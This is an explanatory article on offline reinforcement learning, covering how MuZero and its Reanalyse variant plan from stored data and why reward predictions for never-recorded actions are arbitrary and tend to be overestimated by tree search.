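# Actions a learned model has never seen, and the limit they set on improving a policy from stored data

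## How does an agent plan from stored data?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to choose actions that bring it a high total of numerical rewards. Usually the agent learns by trying actions and adjusting to the rewards it receives. In offline reinforcement learning, it must instead find a better way of acting using only a fixed record of what some earlier decision-maker did, such as a hospital's treatment histories or a robot's logs. Nearly every record leaves some actions out. The agent can only guess what rewards those actions would have brought, and it cannot try them to correct a wrong guess. This limits how far anyone can rely on the agent to improve on the behaviour in the record.

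In 2021, researchers at the AI company DeepMind stated this difficulty in one sentence while explaining how their game-playing program MuZero could learn from past games. Understanding that sentence requires some vocabulary and a fairly close look at how MuZero plans.

### Rewards, policies and values

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment returns a reward $r$ and moves to a next state $s'$. Both the reward and the next state may be random, so *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025) describes a step with a single probability distribution, $p(s', r \mid s, a)$. When rewards are random, the mean reward of an action in a state, $r(s,a)$, is what matters for choosing.

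A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, assigns a probability to each action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, where a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The agent's objective, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it, is the expected return of its policy over a run whose last step is $H$:

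$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the return to expect from that state onwards under the policy $\pi$. An action has a value too: $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking $a$ now and following $\pi$ from then on. The two fit together as

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V^\pi(s')\right],$$

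so an error in the reward of an action goes straight into the value of that action, at full size.

Policy improvement means replacing a policy with one that has a higher expected return, and each replacement is an improvement step. The textbook method alternates between computing $Q^\pi$ for the current policy and switching, in every state, to the action with the highest $Q^\pi$. If the agent keeps exact values in a table, no round makes the policy worse, and repeated rounds lead to the best possible policy. But the method compares all actions, including those the current policy never takes, and it needs a correct reward for each of them. Levine and colleagues recover the method as a special case of a general learning algorithm, and one of their conditions is that the data contain every transition the process allows.

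### Learning without acting

An agent that learns by acting can work towards that condition by itself. If it overrates an action, it will sooner or later take the action, receive less reward than it predicted and lower its estimate. An agent that learns from stored data cannot do this, because it cannot add to its fixed set of recorded states, actions, rewards and next states. The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that chose the recorded actions. Its support consists of the state-action pairs to which it gives a probability above zero. Coverage is a looser term for how well the stored data represent the state-action pairs that some other policy would visit.

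Levine and colleagues point out that an offline algorithm cannot explore. If the data don't include the part of the environment where the high rewards are, it may be impossible to discover them. They set this problem aside on the ground that nothing can be done about it, and assume that the data cover the high-reward transitions well enough. The agent must still answer "what if" questions about courses of action that differ from the recorded ones, because a policy that does exactly what the behaviour policy did will earn exactly the same reward.

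Predicting the outcome of an action that is absent from the data takes extrapolation, which means predicting for inputs unlike those on which the predictor was trained. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) notes that the risk of error extends to actions that are only weakly represented in the data, and that errors can spread because the value estimate for one state feeds into the estimates for the states before it. According to Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that learns by acting can do harm because it explores, while one that learns from stored data can do harm because it cannot check its extrapolations.

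### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero, the program from which MuZero descends, played Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by searching ahead with a perfect simulator of the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with neural networks, whose adjustable parameters they write as $\theta$. MuZero consists of three functions:

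- The representation function, $s^0 = h_\theta(o_1, \dots, o_t)$, turns the observations so far (board positions, or frames of a video game) into an internal state.
- The dynamics function, $r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k)$, takes an internal state and a hypothetical action, and returns a predicted reward and the next internal state.
- The prediction function, $\mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$, takes an internal state and returns a probability for each action and an estimate of the state's value.

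MuZero is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies well from its internal state, not to reconstruct the screen, so that state need not resemble the environment's real state.

Given a state and an action, the dynamics function acts as both a reward predictor, which estimates the reward, and a dynamics model, which predicts an internal representation of the next state. Together, these make up the learned model. The action probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ serve as a policy prior, which determines which actions the search tries first.

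### How tree search produces a better policy

MuZero plans by Monte Carlo tree search ("tree search"), which compares actions by simulating sequences of them in a model. The root of the tree is the current internal state. For each action $a$ at each state $s$ in the tree, the search stores a visit count $N(s,a)$, an average value $Q(s,a)$ and the prior probability $P(s,a)$. One simulation runs as follows.

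It starts at the root and walks down the tree, choosing at each state the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{N(s)}\;\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $N(s)$ is the total of the visit counts of all actions at $s$, and $c$ is a factor that starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly, to about 1.29 after 800 visits. The first term favours actions that have looked good so far, on a scale that MuZero normalises to run from 0 to 1. The second is a bonus for actions that the search has tried little. After 50 visits to a state, an untried action with a prior of 0.1 gets a bonus of about 0.89, and one with the same prior and nine visits gets about 0.09. So the search tries most actions with a reasonable prior at least once, and after that the estimated values increasingly decide.

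When the search reaches the edge of the tree, the dynamics function computes a reward and a new internal state for the chosen action, and the prediction function computes a prior and a value for that state. The search then goes back up the path, adds the predicted rewards along the way to the discounted value at the end, and averages the total into $Q$ for each action on the path.

MuZero runs 800 search simulations per move in board games and 50 in the Atari benchmark video games. The visit counts at the root then define a new policy, which gives an action more probability the larger its share of the visits. This policy is usually better than the prior that guided the search, because it reflects several steps of lookahead. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that playing with search beat playing from the prior alone throughout training. MuZero trains the prior towards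 the visit counts, so each new search starts from a better prior.

During the search itself the environment plays no part. Every reward that enters the comparison is an output of the reward predictor.

### Reanalyse and its three targets

The original MuZero gathers data by playing. The 2019 paper also introduced a variant that searches old time-steps again with the latest parameters, and 80% of its policy updates used the new search result instead of the one from the original game. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) developed this idea into a general algorithm, Reanalyse. Its main setting is the share of training targets that come from stored data, which ranges from 0%, where the agent learns only from play, to 100%, where it never acts during training. The 100% version is called MuZero Unplugged, and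 it scored well on offline benchmarks.

Training picks a stored time-step $t$, computes its internal state, and runs the dynamics function forward through the next $K$ recorded actions. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell_{\text{policy}}(\pi_k, \mathbf{p}^k) + \ell_{\text{value}}(z_k, v^k)\Big] + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell_{\text{reward}}(u_k, r^k).$$

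The index $k$ counts steps from $t$, and each term compares a prediction (the second argument) with a target (the first). The reward sum starts at $k=1$ because a reward needs an action before it. The targets come from quite different places:

| Term | Target | Source of the target | Actions it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | $\pi_k$, visit shares at the root | A fresh tree search in the learned model | Every action the search considers |
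| Value | $z_k$, a return over $n$ steps | Recorded rewards for $n$ steps, then an estimated value | The recorded sequence, then whatever the estimate assumes |
| Reward | $u_k$, the true reward | The stored data | The one action taken |

For Atari, the 2021 version's value target is the sum of five recorded rewards and a value estimate for the state reached, so for five steps it reflects the behaviour policy's choices, good or bad. For a set of simulated robot-control tasks, the target is instead the search's own value estimate, which does not depend on the recorded sequence.

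### One reward for each recorded step

An Atari game has up to 18 actions. When Reanalyse revisits a stored frame, its search can return a probability for each action, and it can repeat the search later with better parameters. But the stored data contain only the reward for the action that the behaviour policy took in that frame, and more searching cannot add the reward for any other. The dynamics model is also trained only on recorded actions, so its training data don't show where another action would have led.

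Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) argue that the policy can be learned independently of the recorded sequence, so a mismatch between the behaviour policy and the new one does no harm there. They consider the reward prediction safe in principle too, because the reward for an action in a given state does not depend on which policy chose it. But if the stored data are very lopsided ("in the extreme an action may never be observed"), the reward function cannot learn the correct prediction for the missing cases, "limiting the maximum policy improvement step". They do not quantify this limit.

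The largest possible improvement step moves the policy to the best action in each state. If the predictor could not learn that action's reward, the search will find the action only if its predicted reward happens to be high enough. Overestimating a bad action's reward is worse than missing the best action, because the search may then move the policy towards the bad action and lower its return.

This also weakens the argument about the policy. The policy target depends on the visit shares, which depend on $Q$, which in turn depends on the predicted rewards. An error in the predicted reward for an untried action therefore affects the policy target, even though that target does not depend on the recorded action in the way that the reward target does. Searching again adds computation but no observations. Bista gives the same warning about Reanalyse, that where the data lack important actions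 or states, planning with the biased model "can confidently improve in the wrong direction".

The policy prior does not necessarily keep the search away from legal actions that the data lack. MuZero rules out illegal moves only at the root of the tree. In the 2019 paper, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that it needs no such filter deeper down because the network quickly learns not to predict actions that never occur in its training trajectories. That works for illegal moves, which the root filter keeps out of every policy target, but a legal action that the behaviour policy never took passes the filter. Reanalyse allocates visits to that action based on its prior and predicted value, and then trains the prior towards the resulting visit count.

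Rewards can be missing for every action, as in *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026), which adapts MuZero to fixed trajectories with no dense reward. The method switches off the reward and value outputs because it has nothing to train them on, and it trains the policy output to copy the recorded actions. This imitation needs no reward predictor, but it gives the agent no basis for preferring any other action to the recorded one.

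### Unseen in one state, unseen everywhere, or merely rare

An action is unseen in a given state if the stored data contains no example of it being taken there. In Ms. Pac-Man, the data may contain thousands of left turns but none at one particular junction with a ghost approaching. The predictor can then generalise from left turns elsewhere, and its guess is good to the extent that this junction resembles the others. If the data contains no left turns in any state, the predictor has no example of their effects, and its output for "left" comes from what it learned about other actions and from the network's design.

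A rare action is less of a problem than an unseen one, because the average of its recorded rewards is a noisy estimate of the true average, and the noise shrinks as records accumulate. More data from the same behaviour policy can help with an unseen action only if the action is in the policy's support, meaning that the policy takes it with nonzero probability. If the policy takes an action in a state with probability one in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that the action is still missing after a thousand visits to that state, but further visits will almost certainly produce it. If the probability is zero, no number of visits under the same policy will produce an example.

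### Three actions, one of them never tried

A very small case contains the whole difficulty. There is one state and there are three actions, A, B and C. Each run ends after a single action, so the return is just the reward, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. The behaviour policy chooses A nine times in ten, B one time in ten and C never. The stored data hold 1,000 runs:

| Action | Times recorded | Mean reward |
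|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.3 |
| B | 100 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | unknown |

The behaviour policy earns $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.32$ on average. Always taking B, the best action on record, earns 0.5, an improvement of 0.18. Although B is rare, there is little doubt that it is better than A. With rewards between 0 and 1, the standard error of an average over 100 runs is at most 0.05, and B's average is 0.2 higher than A's.

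There is only one state, so C is unseen everywhere. The reward term of the loss includes 900 comparisons for A, 100 for B and none for C. The search still needs a reward estimate for C, which the reward predictor supplies. The search chooses B if that estimate is 0.2 and C if it is 0.8. The true mean of C might be 0.9, which would make an improvement of 0.58 possible, or it might be 0.1, in which case a policy that always takes C would get less reward on average than the behaviour policy did. The 1,000 stored runs, and every number the agent computes from them, would be the same in either case.

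## What does a reward predictor say about an action it has never seen?

The simplest reward predictor is a table of the average recorded reward for each action in each state. In the three-action example, it holds 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B. C has no recorded rewards, so its average is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A program that looks up C therefore fails unless the programmer has set a default value.

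A neural network returns a number for any input, even an action that is missing from its training data. You can't tell from the number alone whether it is based on 900 records or none.

### A predictor with four parameters

A very small predictor already behaves like this. It has a bias $b$, which all actions share, and one weight for each action:

$$\hat r(a) = b + w_a$$

Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from some initial values and repeatedly adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the average squared difference between predicted and recorded rewards. Runs with A change $b$ and $w_A$, and runs with B change $b$ and $w_B$, but no run changes $w_C$.

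The squared error is smallest when the predictions for A and B equal their averages, so training moves toward $b + w_A = 0.3$ and $b + w_B = 0.5$. Many settings satisfy both equations. But each training step changes the bias by the sum of its changes to the two weights, so if everything starts at zero, $b$ always equals $w_A + w_B$. Adding the two equations and substituting $b$ for $w_A + w_B$ gives $3b = 0.8$. The bias ends at 0.267, and the weights of A and B end at 0.033 and 0.233. C's weight is still zero, so the prediction for C is 0.267. An agent that takes the action with the highest prediction chooses B over C.

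But programmers usually start a network from random numbers. Suppose C's weight starts at 0.3 and the others at zero. Training leaves C's weight at 0.3, so the prediction for C is 0.567 and the agent chooses C. Both versions fit the 1,000 runs equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer either prediction for C. Each prediction is the sum of C's starting weight and a value learned from fitting A and B.

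This holds for linear predictors in general. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) explains that gradient descent does not change the part of the starting parameters that the data do not constrain. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) similarly shows that if the predictor can fit the data exactly, training on one example at a time ends at the exact fit closest to the starting parameters.

Starting from zero isn't neutral either. Subtract 1 from every reward, so that A averages −0.7 and B −0.5. Each run has only one action, so this doesn't change the ranking of the true rewards. But the bias now ends at −0.4, which is also the prediction for C, so the agent chooses C.

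### What else moves the prediction for C

Weight decay penalizes the size of the parameters, so every training step also shrinks them slightly. Since no data constrain C's weight, it shrinks to zero from any starting value, and the prediction of 0.567 falls back to about 0.267. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves the general version: with a small penalty, gradient descent ends near the smallest solution that fits the data, wherever it began. The original MuZero's loss includes such a penalty. It removes the dependence on the starting weights, but neither 0.267 nor 0.567 is based on any data about C. If the penalty leaves out the bias, the prediction for C becomes 0.4, halfway between the predictions for A and B.

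Shared features let records of one action affect the prediction for another. Suppose B and C both press the fire button in a game, and the predictor has an extra weight for firing. Training attributes some of B's reward to that weight, which raises the prediction for C to 0.36. If C shares the extra weight with A instead, the prediction for C is 0.28. The accuracy of either prediction depends on whether the shared feature matters for reward. Sometimes it does, and extrapolation works.

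When actions are continuous, such as the power of a motor, the predictor takes the action as a number. Let A, B and C be the settings 0, 0.5 and 1, and let the predictor be a straight line. The data for A and B fix the line, so the starting weights no longer matter, and the predicted reward at C is 0.7. This prediction assumes that reward keeps rising at the same rate.

| Predictor | Prediction for C | Action chosen |
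|---|---|---|
| One weight per action, all starting at zero | 0.267 | B |
| The same, with C's weight starting at 0.3 | 0.567 | C |
| Weak weight decay, any start | about 0.267 | B |
| Weak weight decay that leaves out the bias | about 0.4 | B |
| Extra weight shared by B and C, all starting at zero | 0.36 | B |
| Action as a number on a straight line | 0.7 | C |

All six predictors give A about 0.3 and B about 0.5, so checking them against the stored data would not show which to trust on C.

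### The same thing in a neural network

Many networks receive an action as a row of zeros with a single 1 in that action's position. If C never occurs in the training data, in any state, the weights attached to its position are always multiplied by zero, and without weight decay they keep their random starting values. When the network predicts the reward for C, those random values enter the first layer, and the result passes through weights trained on A and B. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure in networks that fit a separate set of numbers for each person or object, where the numbers for one that never appeared in training carry no information.

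There is an exact formula for very wide networks trained to convergence on squared error, which Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, use as their starting point. Write $X$ for the training inputs, $y$ for the recorded rewards, and $f_0$ for the network before training. The trained network's output for an input $x$ is then

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(y - f_0(X)\big).$$

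The function $\Theta$ measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. If training on the recorded examples hardly changes the output for an input, the second term is close to zero, and the prediction is close to the untrained network's output. The formula also holds for the four-parameter predictor. For C, $f_0$ is either 0 or 0.3, and the second term is 0.267 because C shares the bias with A and B.

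DreamerV3, an agent that plans its behaviour inside a learned model, avoids one form of this problem by starting its reward predictor's output weights at zero. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* that randomly initialised reward predictors can predict large rewards, which delay learning. Bad initial predictions only delay an agent like DreamerV3, which collects new experience as it learns, but they can persist for unseen actions when an agent has only stored data.

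### Growing without limit, or levelling off

For continuous actions, a network's predictions beyond the data depend on the type of unit it uses. Rocha and colleagues trained small networks on $x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3. A ReLU network and a sigmoid network both fitted this range almost perfectly. ReLU units are made of straight pieces, so the ReLU network continues in a straight line from the edge. With the edge slope of 6, it would predict about 27 at $x = 6$, where the true value is 36. Sigmoid units flatten out at both ends, and the sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

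*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) looked for this effect in simulated robots. It fitted value networks to four stored datasets, then searched for the action with the highest estimated value in each state. The recorded actions averaged 62% to 84% of the largest possible size, depending on the dataset, while the highest-valued actions averaged 95% to 99%. These networks estimate $Q$, not the immediate reward, but they extrapolate in the same way. The concentration near the limit is what one would expect from a network that continues an upward trend, but it doesn't by itself show that the extreme actions were bad.

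Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard size, limits the growth. Ziomek and colleagues prove that a very wide network without it can give arbitrarily large outputs far from some training sets, while one such layer keeps the output, averaged over random starts, bounded for any training set. But a bounded prediction can still be too high. In the robot experiment, layer normalisation barely changed the result, and the highest-valued actions still averaged 94% to 99% of the maximum. An unseen action within a robot's permitted range is probably too close to the data for this limit to help much.

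### Drift towards a constant

Image and text networks often behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, outputs often move towards one constant value. This value is close to the best single prediction the network could make without using the input, which under squared error is the average training label.

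They tested this on eight datasets of images and product reviews, with three loss functions and with both convolutional networks and transformers. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a separate classifier to tell it from the training data. The classifier's score ran from 0.5 (indistinguishable) to 1 (perfectly distinguishable). As the score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the constant. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the networks' later layers, so the output depended more on the biases, which alone gave roughly the best constant.

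In one experiment, Kang and colleagues used a reward predictor to guide an agent that looked at a photograph and either named one of ten classes, for a reward of +1 if right and −4 if wrong, or abstained for 0. An agent that ignores the photograph and always names the same class earns $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$ on average. As the researchers added noise to the photographs, the predicted rewards moved towards −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, and the agent abstained more often. An ordinary classifier trained on the same task almost never abstained.

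There were exceptions. Images altered on purpose to fool a digit classifier pushed its outputs further from the constant. Speckled "impulse" noise on photographs of faces did the same to a network that estimated age. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. In language models, the constant may not be the overall average. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that answers to unfamiliar questions tend to mirror the labels of the training examples that were also unfamiliar.

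If this drift applied to unseen actions, it would often be safe. A predictor that takes the action as an input would give C the average recorded reward, 0.32, and the agent would still choose B. The drift is less safe when there are many states, because the average is taken over all of them. In a bad state where every recorded action earns about 0.1, an unseen action with a prediction of 0.32 looks better than any recorded one.

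It is also doubtful that the drift applies to an unseen action. Kang and colleagues changed the images and the text in their tests, but not the action. Their reward predictor had a separate output for each action, and its best constant for an action is that action's average recorded reward, which for C is again zero divided by zero. If the network instead takes the action as an input, a new action in a familiar state changes only a small part of that input, whereas their tests changed the whole image.

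Rocha and colleagues attribute the two patterns to different types of network. Outputs grow without limit when the network has few inputs, no normalisation and an unrestricted output. They tend to settle on a constant when the inputs are high-dimensional, when normalisation limits the size of the signals, or when the output is a set of probabilities. A reward predictor that outputs probabilities can still predict very large rewards, though. DreamerV3's predicted reward is a probability-weighted average of fixed values that run to about 485 million in either direction. Rocha and colleagues consider the settled constant the more dangerous error in some ways, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling number than a huge one.

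### Rare actions and absent ones

The reward prediction for a rare action is noisy. If action B gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, its average after one record is either 0 or 1. After four records, the standard error is still 0.25. Collecting the data again could give a different average, but the averages would scatter around the true mean.

The prediction for C is arbitrary because the data contain no rewards for C to average. Retraining from different random initial weights gives a different prediction, and these predictions scatter around a value unrelated to C's true reward. More records of A and B make the predictions for A and B more accurate, but not the prediction for C.

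The prediction for a rare action can also move partway toward the default. Suppose the four-parameter predictor has stronger weight decay, with a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared parameters added to the average squared error. The prediction for A, with 90% of the records, falls only from 0.3 to 0.292. The prediction for B, with 10%, falls from 0.5 to 0.358, and C, which has no records, gets 0.217. The penalty has more influence on an action's prediction when the action makes up a smaller share of the data.

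### Reward error and dynamics error

So far each run has ended after one action, so the only possible mistake was in the predicted reward for that action, which we call reward error. In a longer plan, the dynamics model also has to predict where the action leads. A mistake in that prediction, called dynamics error, makes the plan wrong even if the reward predictor is right about the predicted state.

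In the earlier Ms. Pac-Man example, where a ghost is approaching and the left turn was never recorded, the model makes a reward error if it predicts points for the turn itself when there are none. It makes a dynamics error if it predicts that Ms. Pac-Man slips past the ghost to a row of pellets, when in the real game the ghost catches her first. The points it predicts for eating those pellets may still be correct.

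An agent's design affects which error an unseen action causes. MuZero's dynamics function predicts both the reward and the next state, so one network can get both wrong at once. DreamerV3 predicts the reward from its internal state alone, so an action affects the predicted reward only by changing that state. If an unseen action leads the model to predict the wrong state, the predicted reward can be wrong even if the reward predictor is accurate for every state.

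A model can get the state wrong before the agent considers any action. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated control tasks. When given a picture of an unfamiliar maze, the model could place the agent and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. Its errors were concentrated where it had little training data. In some cases it largely ignored the action, in which case it predicts about the same future for an unseen action as for the recorded ones.

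A standard result called the simulation lemma keeps the two errors apart. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in any predicted reward, and let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest total difference between true and predicted next-state probabilities. In the form that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give, the error in the value of any policy is at most

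$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, values can be as high as 100. A reward error of 0.01 can then change a value by at most 1, while a dynamics error of 0.01 can change it by up to 49.5. Lobel and Parr prove a tighter bound, which lowers the 49.5 to about 33. A wrong transition has a larger effect because the agent can stay off course for the rest of the run. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from the lemma that reward error is not severe compared with dynamics error.

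In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) derive a similar split of the error for agents that choose between computer programs by predicting how each would run. The error in simulating the run can grow with every stage, up to a maximum, while the error in judging the final result counts once.

These comparisons assume that both errors are small everywhere. Each error is the worst case over all states and actions, so a single unseen action can determine its value. If the reward for C could be anything from 0 to 1, the only safe value for $\epsilon_R$ is 1. The first term alone is then 100, the whole range of possible values, even if the dynamics model is perfect.

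## Why does planning pick out the predictor's mistakes?

An agent that plans compares many predictions and acts on the highest, which is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. So the predictions it acts on tend to be too high, even if errors average out to zero across all the unseen actions.

### The highest of ten guesses

Suppose ten unseen actions each have a true mean reward of 0.3, and an eleventh action has a mean reward of 0.5, which the agent can estimate almost exactly from its many records. The prediction for each unseen action has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. The four-parameter predictor would behave roughly like this if it had ten unseen actions with randomly initialized weights.

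The highest of ten independent normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The highest of the ten predictions therefore averages $0.3 + 1.54 \times 0.2 = 0.61$, even though each prediction is right on average. A single prediction has a 16% chance of exceeding 0.5, and there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten does. When that happens, the agent chooses an action worth 0.3 over the one worth 0.5.

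| Unseen actions, each worth 0.3 | Average of the highest prediction | Chance that it exceeds 0.5 | Average reward the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 16% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 29% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.80 | over 99.9% | 0.30 |

Giving the agent more options makes it worse off, because each one is another chance of a large overestimate. *HAVER* (2024), which studies how to estimate the largest of several means, cites Smith and Winkler (2006) as showing that this overestimation can be large when there are few samples or many options. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses their term, the optimizer's curse, for what happens when an offline agent maximises an estimated reward.

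This effect depends heavily on the size of the errors, and also on their being independent. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the most that B's average can have after 100 records, the highest of the ten predictions would average 0.38 and would almost never reach 0.5. So the agent can safely compare well-recorded actions by their predictions. If all ten predictions shared one error, the highest would average 0.3 and would beat the known action only 16% of the time.

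### An overestimate inside tree search

Tree search makes the same comparison one simulation at a time. In the three-action example, suppose the reward predictor predicts 0.8 for action C, whose true mean reward is 0.1. MuZero runs 50 simulations with a policy prior that gives each action a probability of one third. A run ends after one action, so $Q$ is the predicted reward.

1. The first eight simulations go to A and B. An untried action starts with $Q = 0$, while B, the better of the two so far, has a normalised value of 1. C has to wait until its bonus for being untried has grown large enough.
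2. The ninth simulation tries C, and the dynamics function returns 0.8. The normalised scale now runs from 0.3 to 0.8, which puts A at 0, B at 0.4 and C at 1.
3. C now has the highest score every time, and the other 41 simulations go to it too.

| Action | Predicted reward | Visits | Share of visits | True mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 2 | 4% | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 6 | 12% | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 42 | 84% | 0.1 |

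The search that Schrittwieser and colleagues describe computes an action's reward once and reuses the stored value on every later visit, so all 42 visits return the same 0.8. Trying the action 42 times in a real game would expose the mistake.

The policy is next trained to match these visit shares. A policy that followed them would earn 0.156 on average, about half the behaviour policy's 0.32. A second search that uses them as its prior gives C nearly every visit.

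The error also affects the search's estimate of the state's value. MuZero averages over its simulations instead of taking the maximum, which reduces the bias slightly. Here the average is 0.74, while the best action's true value is 0.5. In the robot-control tasks, Reanalyse uses the search's value estimate as a training target, so an inflated average like this would carry over to the value network.

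A larger prediction error does more harm to the search. If the predictor gave C a value of 5 instead of 0.8, B's normalised value would fall from 0.4 to 0.04, and the search could hardly distinguish the two actions that the data cover. With a prior of 0.1 for C, however, the search would not have tried C at all in 50 simulations.

### Why errors grow with depth

Searching deeper helps when the model is correct. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) gives the standard reason. After $H$ exact steps, discounting multiplies any error in the value estimate at the end by $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 90% of the error remains after 10 steps and 37% after 100.

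*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) points out that MuZero learns every function its search uses, so none of the search's steps are exact. Each further step adds another predicted reward, with its own error, and multiplies the number of plans to choose from.

Suppose each of the ten unseen actions leads to a state with ten more of the same kind, and there is no discounting. All 100 two-step plans are truly worth 0.6, but the highest predicted total is about 1.27. The overestimate is 0.67, more than double the 0.31 for one step, because the search can combine an overestimated first action with the most overestimated second action that follows it.

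A real model's errors aren't independent from one step to the next, which can make matters worse. An overrated action may lead to an imagined state unlike any in the data, where the next predictions are even less reliable. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the way tree search goes wrong on stored data. In its experiments on small control tasks, MuZero Unplugged did poorly when it searched deeply with many simulations, and limiting the depth restored much of the lost performance. Earlier work had found MuZero insensitive to search depth, but those agents were still collecting experience, which may have corrected their wrong estimates.

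With continuous actions, the planner can search the whole range for the action whose outcome the model most overestimates. Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, compare this to finding adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to fool a classifier. Their planner samples actions from a model of the recorded behaviour, so it avoids evaluating actions unlike those in the data.

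### What acting would correct

In the ten-action case, an agent that can try actions recovers quickly. On average, only 1.6 of the ten unseen actions have predictions above 0.5. The agent tries the most overrated one first and settles on the action worth 0.5 after one or two such tries, each of which loses 0.2. If the agent has only stored data, retraining produces ten new errors, and the highest prediction is again likely to be an overestimate.

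In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) tested how such an agent acts after training, using two slot-machine arms. The first arm paid out half the time, and the stored data contained no pulls of the second. The researchers trained a strategy lasting about 100 pulls against a set of reward predictors, which disagreed about ten times as much on the unseen arm as on the seen one. In the test, the agent pulled the unseen arm briefly and then kept to whichever arm was better. It lost a little reward this way when the unseen arm was worse and gained much more when the unseen arm was better. An agent with a large penalty for uncertainty stayed with the first arm in every case.

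An underestimate is harder to correct. Suppose C is really worth 0.9 but the predictor gives it 0.2. Tree search then spends about 2 of its 50 visits on C, the policy target gives C about 4%, and later searches start with a lower prior for C. Acting doesn't reliably correct the error either, since an agent that follows its estimates has no reason to try C. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) notes that when agents learn by acting, overestimates can encourage exploration, while underestimates may stop an agent from discovering that a region is valuable. Such agents usually take some random actions, so they may still try C.

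The two errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. If the agent takes an overrated action, its return falls short of the prediction, and whoever runs the agent can see the gap. There is no such gap when it ignores an underrated action like C, and nothing in the data or in its later results shows that C would have given a higher return.

Choosing the action with the highest prediction can sometimes work well. If we add one more unseen action to the ten, with a true value of 0.7 and the same size of prediction error, the agent picks it about 65% of the time and averages about 0.56, more than the known 0.5. Whether this choice works well depends on how many unseen actions are good, which can't be learned from the stored data.

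### Failure with a perfect model

The errors described so far were in the learned model, but planning also picked out mistakes in two studies that replaced the model with the exact rules of the environment. A better model alone may therefore not solve the problem.

Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (*Improve Agents without Retraining*, 2021) added tree search with a perfect simulator to agents that already played Atari games well, so the only estimates in the search were the values at the ends of the branches. The search often lowered the agents' scores, in some games to the level of random play, and the drop was worst when it looked only one step ahead.

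They show why with a frame from Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. The ball is falling, and the correct move is left; the trained agent's own values favour it. In the search, though, moving left leads to a state that the agent knows well and correctly values low, because it is about to lose. The other moves lead to states it rarely saw in training, and its values for those states lie closer to a higher average, so the search moves right. The drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues observed can therefore lead a search to choose the wrong move.

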